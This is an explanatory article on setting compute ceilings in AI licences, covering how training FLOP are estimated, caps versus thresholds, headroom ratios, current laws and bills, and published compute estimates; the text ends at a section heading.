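# Setting compute ceilings in AI licences: how far above typical training needs should they sit?

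## What a compute ceiling limits and what headroom means

A compute ceiling is a legal limit on the computing power that an AI developer may use. It can apply to a single training run, the process in which a model learns from data, or to the stock of chips that a developer may operate. Regulators are interested in computing power because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because a developer can estimate the amount before training begins (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Some proposals for controlling advanced AI go beyond monitoring and would permit training only under a ceiling. Whoever sets the ceiling has to decide how much room to leave between it and what developers ordinarily need.

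### Operations, and operations per second

"Compute" can refer to chips or to the calculations they perform. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or cluster of chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s its speed.

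Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A chip half as fast would take two weeks to reach the same total.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, accepts two methods. One works from the design of the model:

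C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of six. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

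For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A regulator would have learned little about training compute from the parameter count alone. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports training a model of the same size, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the formula, that run used about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth as much.

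In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters are active for any one token, so N should cover only those. The formula also leaves out operations added by very long training texts. In practice the error can be small. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the formula with a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre (not Heim and Koessler's paper of the same title). The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%.

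The other method starts from the machines:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large training runs; Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60% for language models. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. Suppose a developer runs 2,000 of them at 40% utilisation for 91 days, or 7.9 million seconds:

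2,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.9 × 10^6) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

So 2,000 H100s would take about three months to train the 70-billion-parameter model. If a regulator knew the chips and the dates but had to guess the utilisation, its estimate for those three months could fall anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, based on the range of utilisation that Erben and colleagues report. The European Commission asks providers for estimates accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues note that the two methods can differ by as much as a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs.

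### Thresholds, caps and allowances

A legal rule can use a FLOP figure as a threshold or as a cap. A compute threshold is a level above which training stays lawful but legal duties begin, such as notifying an authority or testing the model for dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler recommend thresholds as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and most compute figures now in law are thresholds. A compute cap, or ceiling, is a level that nobody subject to it may exceed.

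One scheme can include both a monitoring threshold and a cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would monitor training runs from 10^22 FLOP and prohibit them above 10^24. The upper number is a cap because it forbids training, although the treaty calls it the "Strict Threshold". The wider literature uses "threshold" just as loosely. For example, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines a compute threshold as the quantity above which a violation becomes possible.

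A compute allowance is the amount that one licence holder or one country may use under a cap. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of a budget of 10^21 FLOP that renews every month. An allowance of that kind limits total use over a period. A developer with a yearly allowance of 10^25 FLOP would have to stop after one run of that size, whereas a developer limited to 10^25 FLOP per run could do ten in a year.

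### Limits on a run and limits on hardware

Barnett also distinguishes caps on FLOP from caps on hardware. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips that a developer may own and use. His example is 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, which is five H100s or sixteen A100s. Converting one kind of cap into the other requires a time period. Five H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 5 × 10^21 operations in a month, so this hardware cap allows about five times as much compute as the monthly budget of 10^21 FLOP.

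A hardware cap alone does not limit the size of a training run, because a developer can train for longer. The developer with 2,000 H100s can train the 70-billion-parameter model in three months, reach 10^25 FLOP in just under five months, and reach 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. A regulator who wants a hardware cap to keep runs below a certain size therefore has to assume a longest plausible duration. Erben and colleagues put state-of-the-art runs at two to four months and report a belief that such runs are unlikely ever to exceed a year.

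A limit per run has the opposite gap, since it doesn't restrict how many runs a developer may do. It also requires someone to decide what counts as one run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes this weakness in caps built into individual chips, because a developer could split a large run into many small ones that each stay under the limit.

A FLOP cap and a hardware cap also restrict different activities. Of the 36 innovations in training methods that Barnett catalogued, nine took a negligible number of operations to develop, though testing such methods can require many chips. One of the nine, ZeRO, spreads the memory burden of training across many chips, and its development used hardware with a combined speed of 50,000 trillion FLOP/s. A FLOP cap would hardly have affected that work, but the hardware cap Barnett uses as an example would have limited ZeRO's developers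 to a tenth of the hardware they used.

Developers also use chips for much besides the final training run. They run experiments, many of which fail, and answer users' requests once a model is in service. The European Commission's count of training compute excludes exploratory research and testing, but includes the generation of private synthetic training data, even samples the developer later discards. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, before any fine-tuning. A hardware cap covers all of this activity, so a developer can need considerably more chips than its largest run would suggest.

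### Licences and duties to report

A licence is advance permission from an authority for an activity that is otherwise forbidden. It normally comes with conditions, which can include a compute ceiling. Under a reporting duty, a developer needs no permission but must tell the authority what it is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a US rule, revoked in January 2025, that required cloud providers to report clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second, the peak speed of roughly 100,000 H100s. Providers could run clusters above that threshold as long as they reported them, but a licence holder that trains past its ceiling breaches its licence even if it reports the training.

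Proposed international agreements often require permission in advance. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that four would require an authority to approve training before it starts. Two of the eight would license developers or users.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) uses "licence" in a different, technical sense, to describe a digital file that a chip reads. A meter on the chip records some measure of use, and the chip slows down or stops when no valid licence is present. An authority could enforce a legal ceiling by issuing digital licences that expire when the allowance is used up, or it could rely on inspectors and audits instead.

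### The headroom ratio

The distance between a ceiling and ordinary need is easiest to express as a ratio:

headroom ratio = ceiling ÷ typical training need

A ratio of 1 leaves no spare room. If the 70-billion-parameter model is the typical case and the cap is 10^25 FLOP, the ratio is 10^25 ÷ (6.3 × 10^24), or about 1.6. The run would still fit under the cap if it needed 30% more compute than estimated, but if it needed twice the estimate, it would use 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the cap.

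The ratio can also fall below 1. The draft treaty's prohibition starts at 10^24 FLOP, but its drafters note that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they place near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. For that model, the treaty's ratio is about 0.3.

The typical training need is the compute that a stated group of developers ordinarily uses for a stated purpose, so a headroom ratio means little until we know which group it refers to. In the table, the cap stays at 10^25 FLOP and only the training run that represents typical need changes. The two small models come from a list of openly available models in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. Grok-3, released by xAI in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

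| Run taken as typical | Training compute (FLOP) | Headroom ratio under a cap of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model | 1.6 × 10^23 | about 60 |
| Qwen3-8B, a larger one | 1.7 × 10^24 | about 6 |
| The 70-billion-parameter example | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 |
| Grok-3 | more than 10^26 | below 0.1 |

A cap of 10^25 FLOP can thus be sixty times typical need or less than a tenth of it, depending on which developers are counted. It looks generous if the group is all developers, most of whom train small models or none, but it looks like a ban if the group is those training the largest models. Licence holders are the natural group for a licensing scheme, but the scheme's rules determine who they are. Suppose developers need a licence only for runs above 10^24 FLOP. Of the dozen small models that *UberWeb* lists, only Qwen3-8B would require one. Excluding the other eleven raises the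 typical need of licence holders and lowers the headroom ratio, even though the ceiling hasn't changed.

### Binding and slack caps

A cap is binding if it changes what developers do, and slack if it doesn't. A ratio above 1 means that the cap is slack for the current typical run, but developers seldom want to repeat the same run. With a ratio of 1.6, the developer in the example could not double the size of its model and keep the same training data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion to make the best use of compute. Under that rule, the developer could train a model about a quarter larger on about a quarter more text.

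Growth in training compute uses up the margin quickly. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If a developer's needs grew at that pace, the headroom from a ratio of 1.6 would last four months, and the headroom from a ratio of 10 would last about twenty. Improvements in algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of compute buys, have the opposite effect. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. A fixed FLOP cap therefore becomes more restrictive for a developer trying to keep up with the frontier, and less restrictive for one who only wants to match what others could do last year.

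The ceiling could sit close to ordinary training requirements or well above them. For the example developer, the choice might be between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The lower ceiling leaves little room for a run much larger than any the licensing authority has examined. However, honest developers could exceed it through measurement error or a modest increase in scale, and the authority would have to revise it often. A ceiling of 10^26 mostly avoids those problems, but it would let the developer multiply its training compute by sixteen without asking anyone.

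When a licence caps hardware, headroom also affects breakout time, which is how long a developer that stops obeying the cap would need to complete a forbidden run with the chips it already has. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 H100s would need about four years to complete a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP. A licence that allowed ten times as many chips to provide generous headroom would cut that to less than five months.

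## Deciding whether the number triggers duties or forbids training

A rule-maker who writes a compute figure into law first has to decide whether it will be a threshold, which triggers extra duties, or a cap, which forbids larger training runs. The headroom between that figure and ordinary need determines how many developers take on the duties under a threshold, or give up a training run under a cap.

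### Present laws and bills

Legislators have so far chosen to trigger duties. As Heim and Koessler set out, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed reporting duties above 10^26 FLOP. Three American states have since passed their own laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, describes as transparency legislation. Such laws require developers to disclose what they are doing about risk, but not to get anyone's approval.

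Two US Senate bills would go further and give the federal government some control over the release of models. One is S. 2938, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. The other is S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*.

| Law or bill | Line | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The provider notifies the European Commission, evaluates the model, reduces systemic risks, reports serious incidents and secures the model against theft |
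| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 operations | The company tells the government about current and planned training, and reports its security measures and test results |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The developer publishes a report when it releases a model and reports critical safety incidents; one with yearly revenue above $500 million also publishes a safety framework |
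| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Large developers publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours |
| S. 2938 (bill) | 10^26 operations | The developer may not deploy the model unless it takes part in a federal testing programme |
| S. 5616 (bill) | 10^26 operations | The developer tests the model before deployment, and a federal official may prohibit deployment |

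None of these figures is a limit above which training itself is unlawful. Even the two Senate bills would apply only when a developer wants to deploy a model. The table contains no equivalent to the draft treaty that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP.

### A veto on release

S. 5616 shows how far a bill can move towards licensing without limiting training. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced it on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. It would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, led by an Under Secretary, in the Department of Commerce.

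The bill would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and users in the United States could access it. The model also had to be either broadly capable and general-purpose, or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. A model built only to forecast the weather would have been outside the bill, whatever its size.

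The Under Secretary would design a test of whether a model increased chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The baseline would be what a person could do without access to a model of this kind. Anyone who wanted to deploy a covered model would run the test and submit the results. The Under Secretary could then open a review, which had to finish within 90 days, and could prohibit deployment if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security.

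A developer that was refused was entitled to an explanation. It could request a second review, again lasting up to 90 days, and could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had another 90 days. Going through these stages one after another could delay the model by about nine months.

The Under Secretary could veto only deployment, which the bill defined as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, for example by selling it or publishing it openly. A company could therefore train a model with 10^27 FLOP and use it for internal research without facing a veto.

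The bill also addressed training indirectly, by requiring data centres with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second to report their facilities. At 40% utilisation, such a site needs about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. The government would therefore have known where a developer could complete a covered run in a month, but the veto would not have given it the power to stop the run.

This order puts a financial risk on the developer, which pays for the training before it learns whether it may sell the result. Some developers might respond by training smaller models, so a veto on release can restrain training indirectly. A licence to train would remove that uncertainty, but the authority would have to decide before there was a model to test, relying on the developer's plans and on numbers such as training compute.

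### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler think compute is currently the best measure for finding models that deserve scrutiny, but a poor one for deciding what their developers must ultimately do.

Their case for using compute as a filter starts from scaling laws, the regular relationships between training compute and a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and more capable models can do more damage if they are misused or behave in unintended ways. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can confirm how much a customer used without learning the customer's trade secrets. The threshold is hard to evade by cutting compute, because a developer that does so will generally get a weaker model. And because large runs are expensive, a high threshold mostly spares small firms.

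Compute tracks capability only roughly, and risk even more roughly, so a compute threshold may catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler would therefore use the threshold to help regulators see which risky models are coming and to make companies spend enough on understanding the risks. They would accept precautionary safety measures that start automatically at a given compute level, provided the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary. Tests of the model's capabilities should normally determine which measures stay.

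*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers compute thresholds alongside direct limits on risk. Regulators in other industries often state how much risk they will accept. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. A rule of this kind would be the most principled option for AI, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to support one.

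Koessler and colleagues recommend first deciding how much risk is tolerable, for instance how far an AI system may raise the chance of a successful biological attack. Analysts then trace the ways a model could contribute to such an attack and work out which capabilities would push the risk past the tolerable level. Those capabilities become the thresholds at which the developer must add safety measures before going ahead. Compute is used only to help identify models early, not to decide whether their risk is acceptable.

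To derive a compute cap the same way, a rule-maker would also have to estimate the amount of training compute at which the worrying capability appears. That estimate would be very uncertain. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can match the effect of a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

Suppose a dangerous capability appears at 10^26 FLOP in models without such improvements. With them, it could appear somewhere between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A cap meant to rule out the capability would have to be set at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, where it would also forbid many runs that would never have produced it. A filter at the same level would cover the same runs, but developers could still test the models and use the harmless ones.

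Counting later training towards the total, as the EU and SB 53 do, doesn't solve this. In the evidence Heim and Koessler had in 2024, fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as the main run. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, leaving aside one small robotics model. At those proportions, a developer could greatly improve a model while barely raising the count. The problem would shrink if developers began to use a large part of their compute for later training, because the count would then reflect more of the improvement.

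### Lines below, at and above the frontier

The same compute threshold can work well as a filter that triggers duties but poorly as a cap that forbids training. Heim and Koessler warn that a low threshold may cover too many models and a high one may miss dangerous ones. Which error a rule-maker makes depends on how the threshold compares with the largest training runs of the day.

A threshold below the frontier covers models that people already use, along with everything larger. If it only triggers duties, the usual drawback is unnecessary work, because regulators have evidence about many of those models and most may prove harmless. The EU's threshold is now below the frontier, since Grok-3 took more than ten times as much compute. A cap at the same level would prohibit developers from repeating training runs they have already completed. Unless the cap also restricted the use of existing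 models, newcomers could not lawfully match the products of companies that trained early.

A threshold that triggers duties covers only a few developers at first if it is set at the frontier, meaning the compute used in the largest current training runs. If that compute grows fourfold a year, the threshold will be a quarter of the frontier after one year and a sixteenth after two, so it will gradually cover more developers. A cap that forbids training above the same level would hold the largest runs at their present size.

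Executive Order 14110 set its compute threshold above the frontier. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to cross it was Grok-3, which came out sixteen months after the order and one month after President Trump revoked it. The duty covered planned training as well as runs under way, so even a high threshold could have given officials advance warning before any finished model crossed it. A cap set above the frontier takes nothing from developers on the first day and lets them keep growing until they reach it, which is the case for generous headroom. But the authority then has to judge runs of a size that nobody has yet tried.

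### Why errors cost more under a prohibition

An error in a filter can be corrected because the model exists and people can examine it. The AI Act allows corrections in both directions. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that, because of its particular characteristics, the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable. A provider whose model is wrongly flagged therefore loses some money and time, and a missed model may still come under the rules later.

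A cap prevents the first kind of correction. If the authority forbids a run that would have produced a harmless model, nobody gets the evidence that the model would have been harmless. The authority could learn something from smaller models and from runs abroad, but it could not test the forbidden model directly. A ceiling that is far too low can therefore persist without clear proof of the mistake, even though developers will complain about it.

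Measurement errors are also more serious under a cap than under a threshold that triggers duties. Suppose a developer estimates its run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure is 30% higher, 1.17 × 10^25. Under a notification threshold of 10^25, the developer has missed a notification and can send it late. Under a cap of 10^25, it has completed a forbidden run, and the authority has to decide whether to punish an honest mistake or order the destruction of the model. Developers also have more to gain from deliberately understating their compute when the alternative is giving up the run.

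These are reasons for leaving more room under a cap, or for not using one. They don't show that a filter is always better, because a filter depends on somebody finding the danger in time and being able to act on it. A simple comparison makes the disagreement easier to see. Let p be the chance that a run above the line produces a dangerous model, m the chance that later scrutiny misses the danger or comes too late, H the harm in that case, and B the benefit lost by forbidding the run. Leaving aside the cost of the scrutiny itself, a prohibition does better than a filter when:

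p × m × H > B

With invented values of 1% for p and 10% for m, the harm has to be more than 1,000 times the lost benefit to justify a prohibition. If scrutiny always came too late, m would be 100% and the harm would only have to be more than 100 times the lost benefit.

The choice depends largely on when the danger arises. If harm comes mainly from customers misusing a released model, tests before release have a fair chance of preventing it, and the argument for using the number only to trigger duties is strong. That argument weakens if the developer could lose control of a model during training or internal use, or if thieves could steal the model before anyone had tested it. A rule like S. 5616, which allows a refusal only at deployment, would come too late in those cases. An authority could require earlier tests and better security, and would have a reason to forbid the run only if it doubted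 that those measures would work.

### Covering companies instead of models

Other critics object to using a model's training compute even as a trigger. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should instead cover the large companies that develop the most powerful systems. American regulators already treat banks and insurers this way, partly because their risky products change too quickly for rules about each product.

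Ball and Ramakrishnan object to model-based rules partly on technical grounds. A powerful AI system can combine several models with other software, and its abilities also depend on how much computing power it uses while running. Training compute measures neither of these things, and a rule based on it may quickly become outdated. They doubt that letting a regulator update the criteria would easily solve the problem.

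The objection is stronger against a per-run cap than against a threshold. A developer that reaches the cap can use its remaining chips to run the model for longer or to join several permitted models together. A regulator that used the compute figure only to decide which companies to supervise could look at those activities too. Company-based coverage also suits a compute allowance or a hardware cap better than a limit on each run.

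Lawmakers can base coverage on both the model and the developer's finances. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with both a large model and large revenue. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's framework for federal law would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a safety framework, release a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. A government agency could block models that posed unacceptable risks.

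The spending test covers well-funded laboratories with little revenue yet, which a revenue test alone would miss. But a developer with $400 million in revenue and $900 million in research spending would fall outside the framework, however large its training runs. That may be tolerable when the consequence is a missing report. If the number were a prohibition, though, the exemption would let a mid-sized company do a training run that its larger competitors could not. A cap on dangerous training must therefore apply to everyone able to do it, even if only large companies have to file regular reports.

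### Capability thresholds and what a developer can know in advance

The most direct alternative to a compute cap is a limit on what models can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation on frontier models and says that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology outlet, reports that he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the levels, which the essay does not specify.

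La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the same power to block training but doesn't compare it to compute caps. Amodei's preference deserves attention because he runs a company that trains such models, but that also gives him a stake in the outcome. A compute cap would restrict Anthropic's next run by a fixed amount, while the effect of an unspecified capability threshold depends on choices an agency has yet to make. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* think his plan is too weak, and Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI.

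Capability thresholds are arguably fairer and more accurate. A developer could keep a large but harmless model, while one that reached a dangerous capability with little compute would still be covered. More efficient algorithms wouldn't make the limit obsolete, as they do with a fixed compute limit. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's earlier framework would also move from compute to capability in time, because the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall.

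Those who favour compute reply that a developer can estimate the training compute of a planned run, but nobody can test the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. Heim and Koessler make this point about filters, which have to use measures available early in a model's life. It matters even more for a rule meant to stop training, because an authority that waits for a completed test can prohibit release, restrict internal use or refuse the next run, but cannot prevent the run that produced the model.

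Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have recently discussed limits based on pretraining loss, which is a model's prediction error after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Laboratories would each adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

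A loss limit would respond to some of the progress that a compute cap misses. If a developer found a method that reached the same loss with half the compute, it would reach the loss limit after half as many operations, whereas a compute cap would let it use the saved compute to train a better model. Developers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Kaplan notes, so the measure isn't purely retrospective.

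Pretraining loss does not reflect later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward to write code or solve scientific problems. Two models with the same pretraining loss could therefore end up with very different abilities. Kaplan himself considers loss an excellent research tool but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Forecasts of loss or capability are also harder for an outsider to verify, because they rely on the developer's own methods and past results, whereas compute can be checked from the chips and the length of the run.

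A licensing authority could allow training up to a stated number of operations, then require the developer to stop and test the partly trained model before receiving permission to continue. Training past that number without permission would breach the licence, but the prohibition would last only until the test. If the number were set too low, it would delay a harmless model rather than prevent its training altogether.

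## Measuring what training runs need

An authority needs a figure for typical training need to work out a headroom ratio, but two careful analysts can reach very different figures for the same model. They may count different operations, and they may have to guess because the developers of the largest models publish little about how they trained them. The authority can at least decide which operations to count.

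### Which operations belong in the count

Training starts with pre-training and continues with post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on selected examples. The developer may also use existing models to write synthetic training data, abandon runs that go wrong, and carry out many smaller experiments.

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025) counts the compute used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It doesn't mention synthetic data, abandoned runs or experiments. The statute lists only what the count "shall include", so a regulator might argue for adding more, but a developer could reasonably leave those items out.

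For the 10^25 systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission says a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Below that threshold, the provider counts only the operations that directly update the model's parameters.

The Commission's exemption for exploratory research covers work that developers learned from but that did not change the model. Providers may also leave out the compute used to train reward models (which score outputs during reinforcement learning) and to generate synthetic data that anyone can download.

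Some of these exclusions would cause trouble under a cap. A developer that scraps a failed run and keeps only the lessons can probably leave that run's compute out of its count. But if it starts the next run from the failed run's saved parameters, the earlier compute counts, because the guidelines include the compute behind any weights that a provider reuses. An inspector would need to know whether the developer reused the parameters. The exclusion for public data also gives a developer near the limit an odd incentive to publish its synthetic data set, since doing so could lower its count.

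Distillation, training one model to imitate another, is the largest gap in the compute count. The Commission doesn't add the parent model's training compute to the new model's total, although it does count the compute used to generate private data with the parent. That makes sense for a reporting threshold, since the parent's training is counted separately. But if somebody trained the parent before a cap took effect, or in a country without one, a licence holder could obtain much of the parent's ability with little counted compute.

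### One developer under both rules

Suppose a developer trains the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training. The other amounts in the table are invented.

| Activity | Operations (10^24 FLOP) | In SB 53's definition? | In the Commission's count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.3 | yes | yes |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1 | yes | yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | yes | yes |
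| Private synthetic data | 2.5 | no mention | yes |
| Reward model and evaluations | 0.5 | no mention | no |
| Abandoned run, nothing reused | 3.0 | no mention | no |
| Experiments | 26.0 | no mention | no |
| **Total** | **40.0** | **8.0** | **10.5** |

Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, this developer's headroom ratio is 1.6 if the authority follows Heim and Koessler and counts only the main run, and 1.25 if it counts only the items that SB 53 lists. On the Commission's count the ratio is 0.95, so the developer has broken the law. The SB 53 and Commission totals differ by about 30%, as much as the estimating error that the Commission tolerates.

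Counting compute broadly matters more for a cap than for a reporting threshold, because a developer close to a cap has a strong reason to move work into an exempt category. It could, for instance, train on less text but use much more compute to generate better synthetic text. But broad counts are harder to check. One synthetic data set may feed several models, and somebody has to decide how to divide the compute used to make it among them. SB 53 reflects this difficulty by requiring California's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it.

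The authority has to measure need and the ceiling in the same way, whatever rule it picks. Public estimates are usually based on parameters and training tokens, or on the chips used in the final run, so they leave out most of the compute used to generate synthetic data. If an authority took a figure of 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP from such an estimate and added a 25% margin, it would set the cap at 10^25. If it then enforced the cap using the Commission's count, which includes synthetic data generation, the developer whose training run it had used to estimate typical need would be over the limit.

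### What published estimates show

The Commission has once set a compute threshold by measuring existing models, to define when a model counts as general-purpose. It estimated the compute used to train eight widely used models with roughly one billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, with a median of about 1.6 × 10^23. The Commission then set the threshold at 10^23, about two-thirds of the median, so that nearly all the models would exceed it. A licence ceiling could be set in much the same way, except that the chosen group's ordinary runs would need to fall below it.

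For larger models, the main public source is Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI calls a model "notable" if it has a paper with more than 1,000 citations, a state-of-the-art result, historical importance or significant use. A median for notable models would mix academic papers with commercial products, a group no licensing scheme would cover. Epoch AI also labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute at its release, and "large-scale" if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. By October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 127 models known to exceed 10^23 FLOP and another 94 that probably did.

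Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, in a list that ends in mid-2025, and gives compute figures for 25 of them. The median is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25, and 16 of the 25 models used at least as much as GPT-4. Twenty-one used between 1 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Only Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, and Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, used more than 10^26.

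The list leaves out another 22 models that may have exceeded 10^25. It contains no biology, audio or game-playing models, and the image generators that Epoch AI examined all seemed to fall below 10^25. The number of models above that threshold should keep rising. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

Many of these figures are rough. When a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often estimates compute from the model's test scores, using the relationship between scores and compute in models where it knows both. To check the method, it hid the known compute of some models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one of Meta's Llama 3 models, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate was 2.0 × 10^25. An authority relying on that estimate to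 enforce a 10^25 FLOP cap would have wrongly accused Meta of using twice the limit.

GPT-4.5 shows the same problem near the top of the range. The list puts its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In separate work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that would be between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Even the low end is nearly double the listed figure. The chip-based estimate seems better because it uses evidence about the cluster, including satellite images. A licensing authority could avoid the guesswork by demanding the developer's own records.

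### Growth, and the missing figures for 2026

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010. For frontier language models since 2020, it estimates growth of about five times a year, with a 90% confidence interval from four to six. The gap between the ends of that interval widens quickly. Over two years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute needs by 16, and sixfold growth multiplies them by 36.

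The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. No reliable estimate appears to be public for the closed flagship models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successors. Extending the fivefold trend from Grok 4 would put the largest run of mid-2026 at about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, but the recent history of OpenAI's models gives a reason to distrust that extrapolation.

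GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI appears to have concentrated on post-training, and matching GPT-4.5's total would have taken more time and compute than it could spare under market pressure. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Still, a forecast that the next flagship would need five times GPT-4.5's compute would have overestimated GPT-5's by more than a factor of five.

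Although OpenAI's compute need per run fell, its need per year rose. Its research and development spending on compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

### How much goes on experiments

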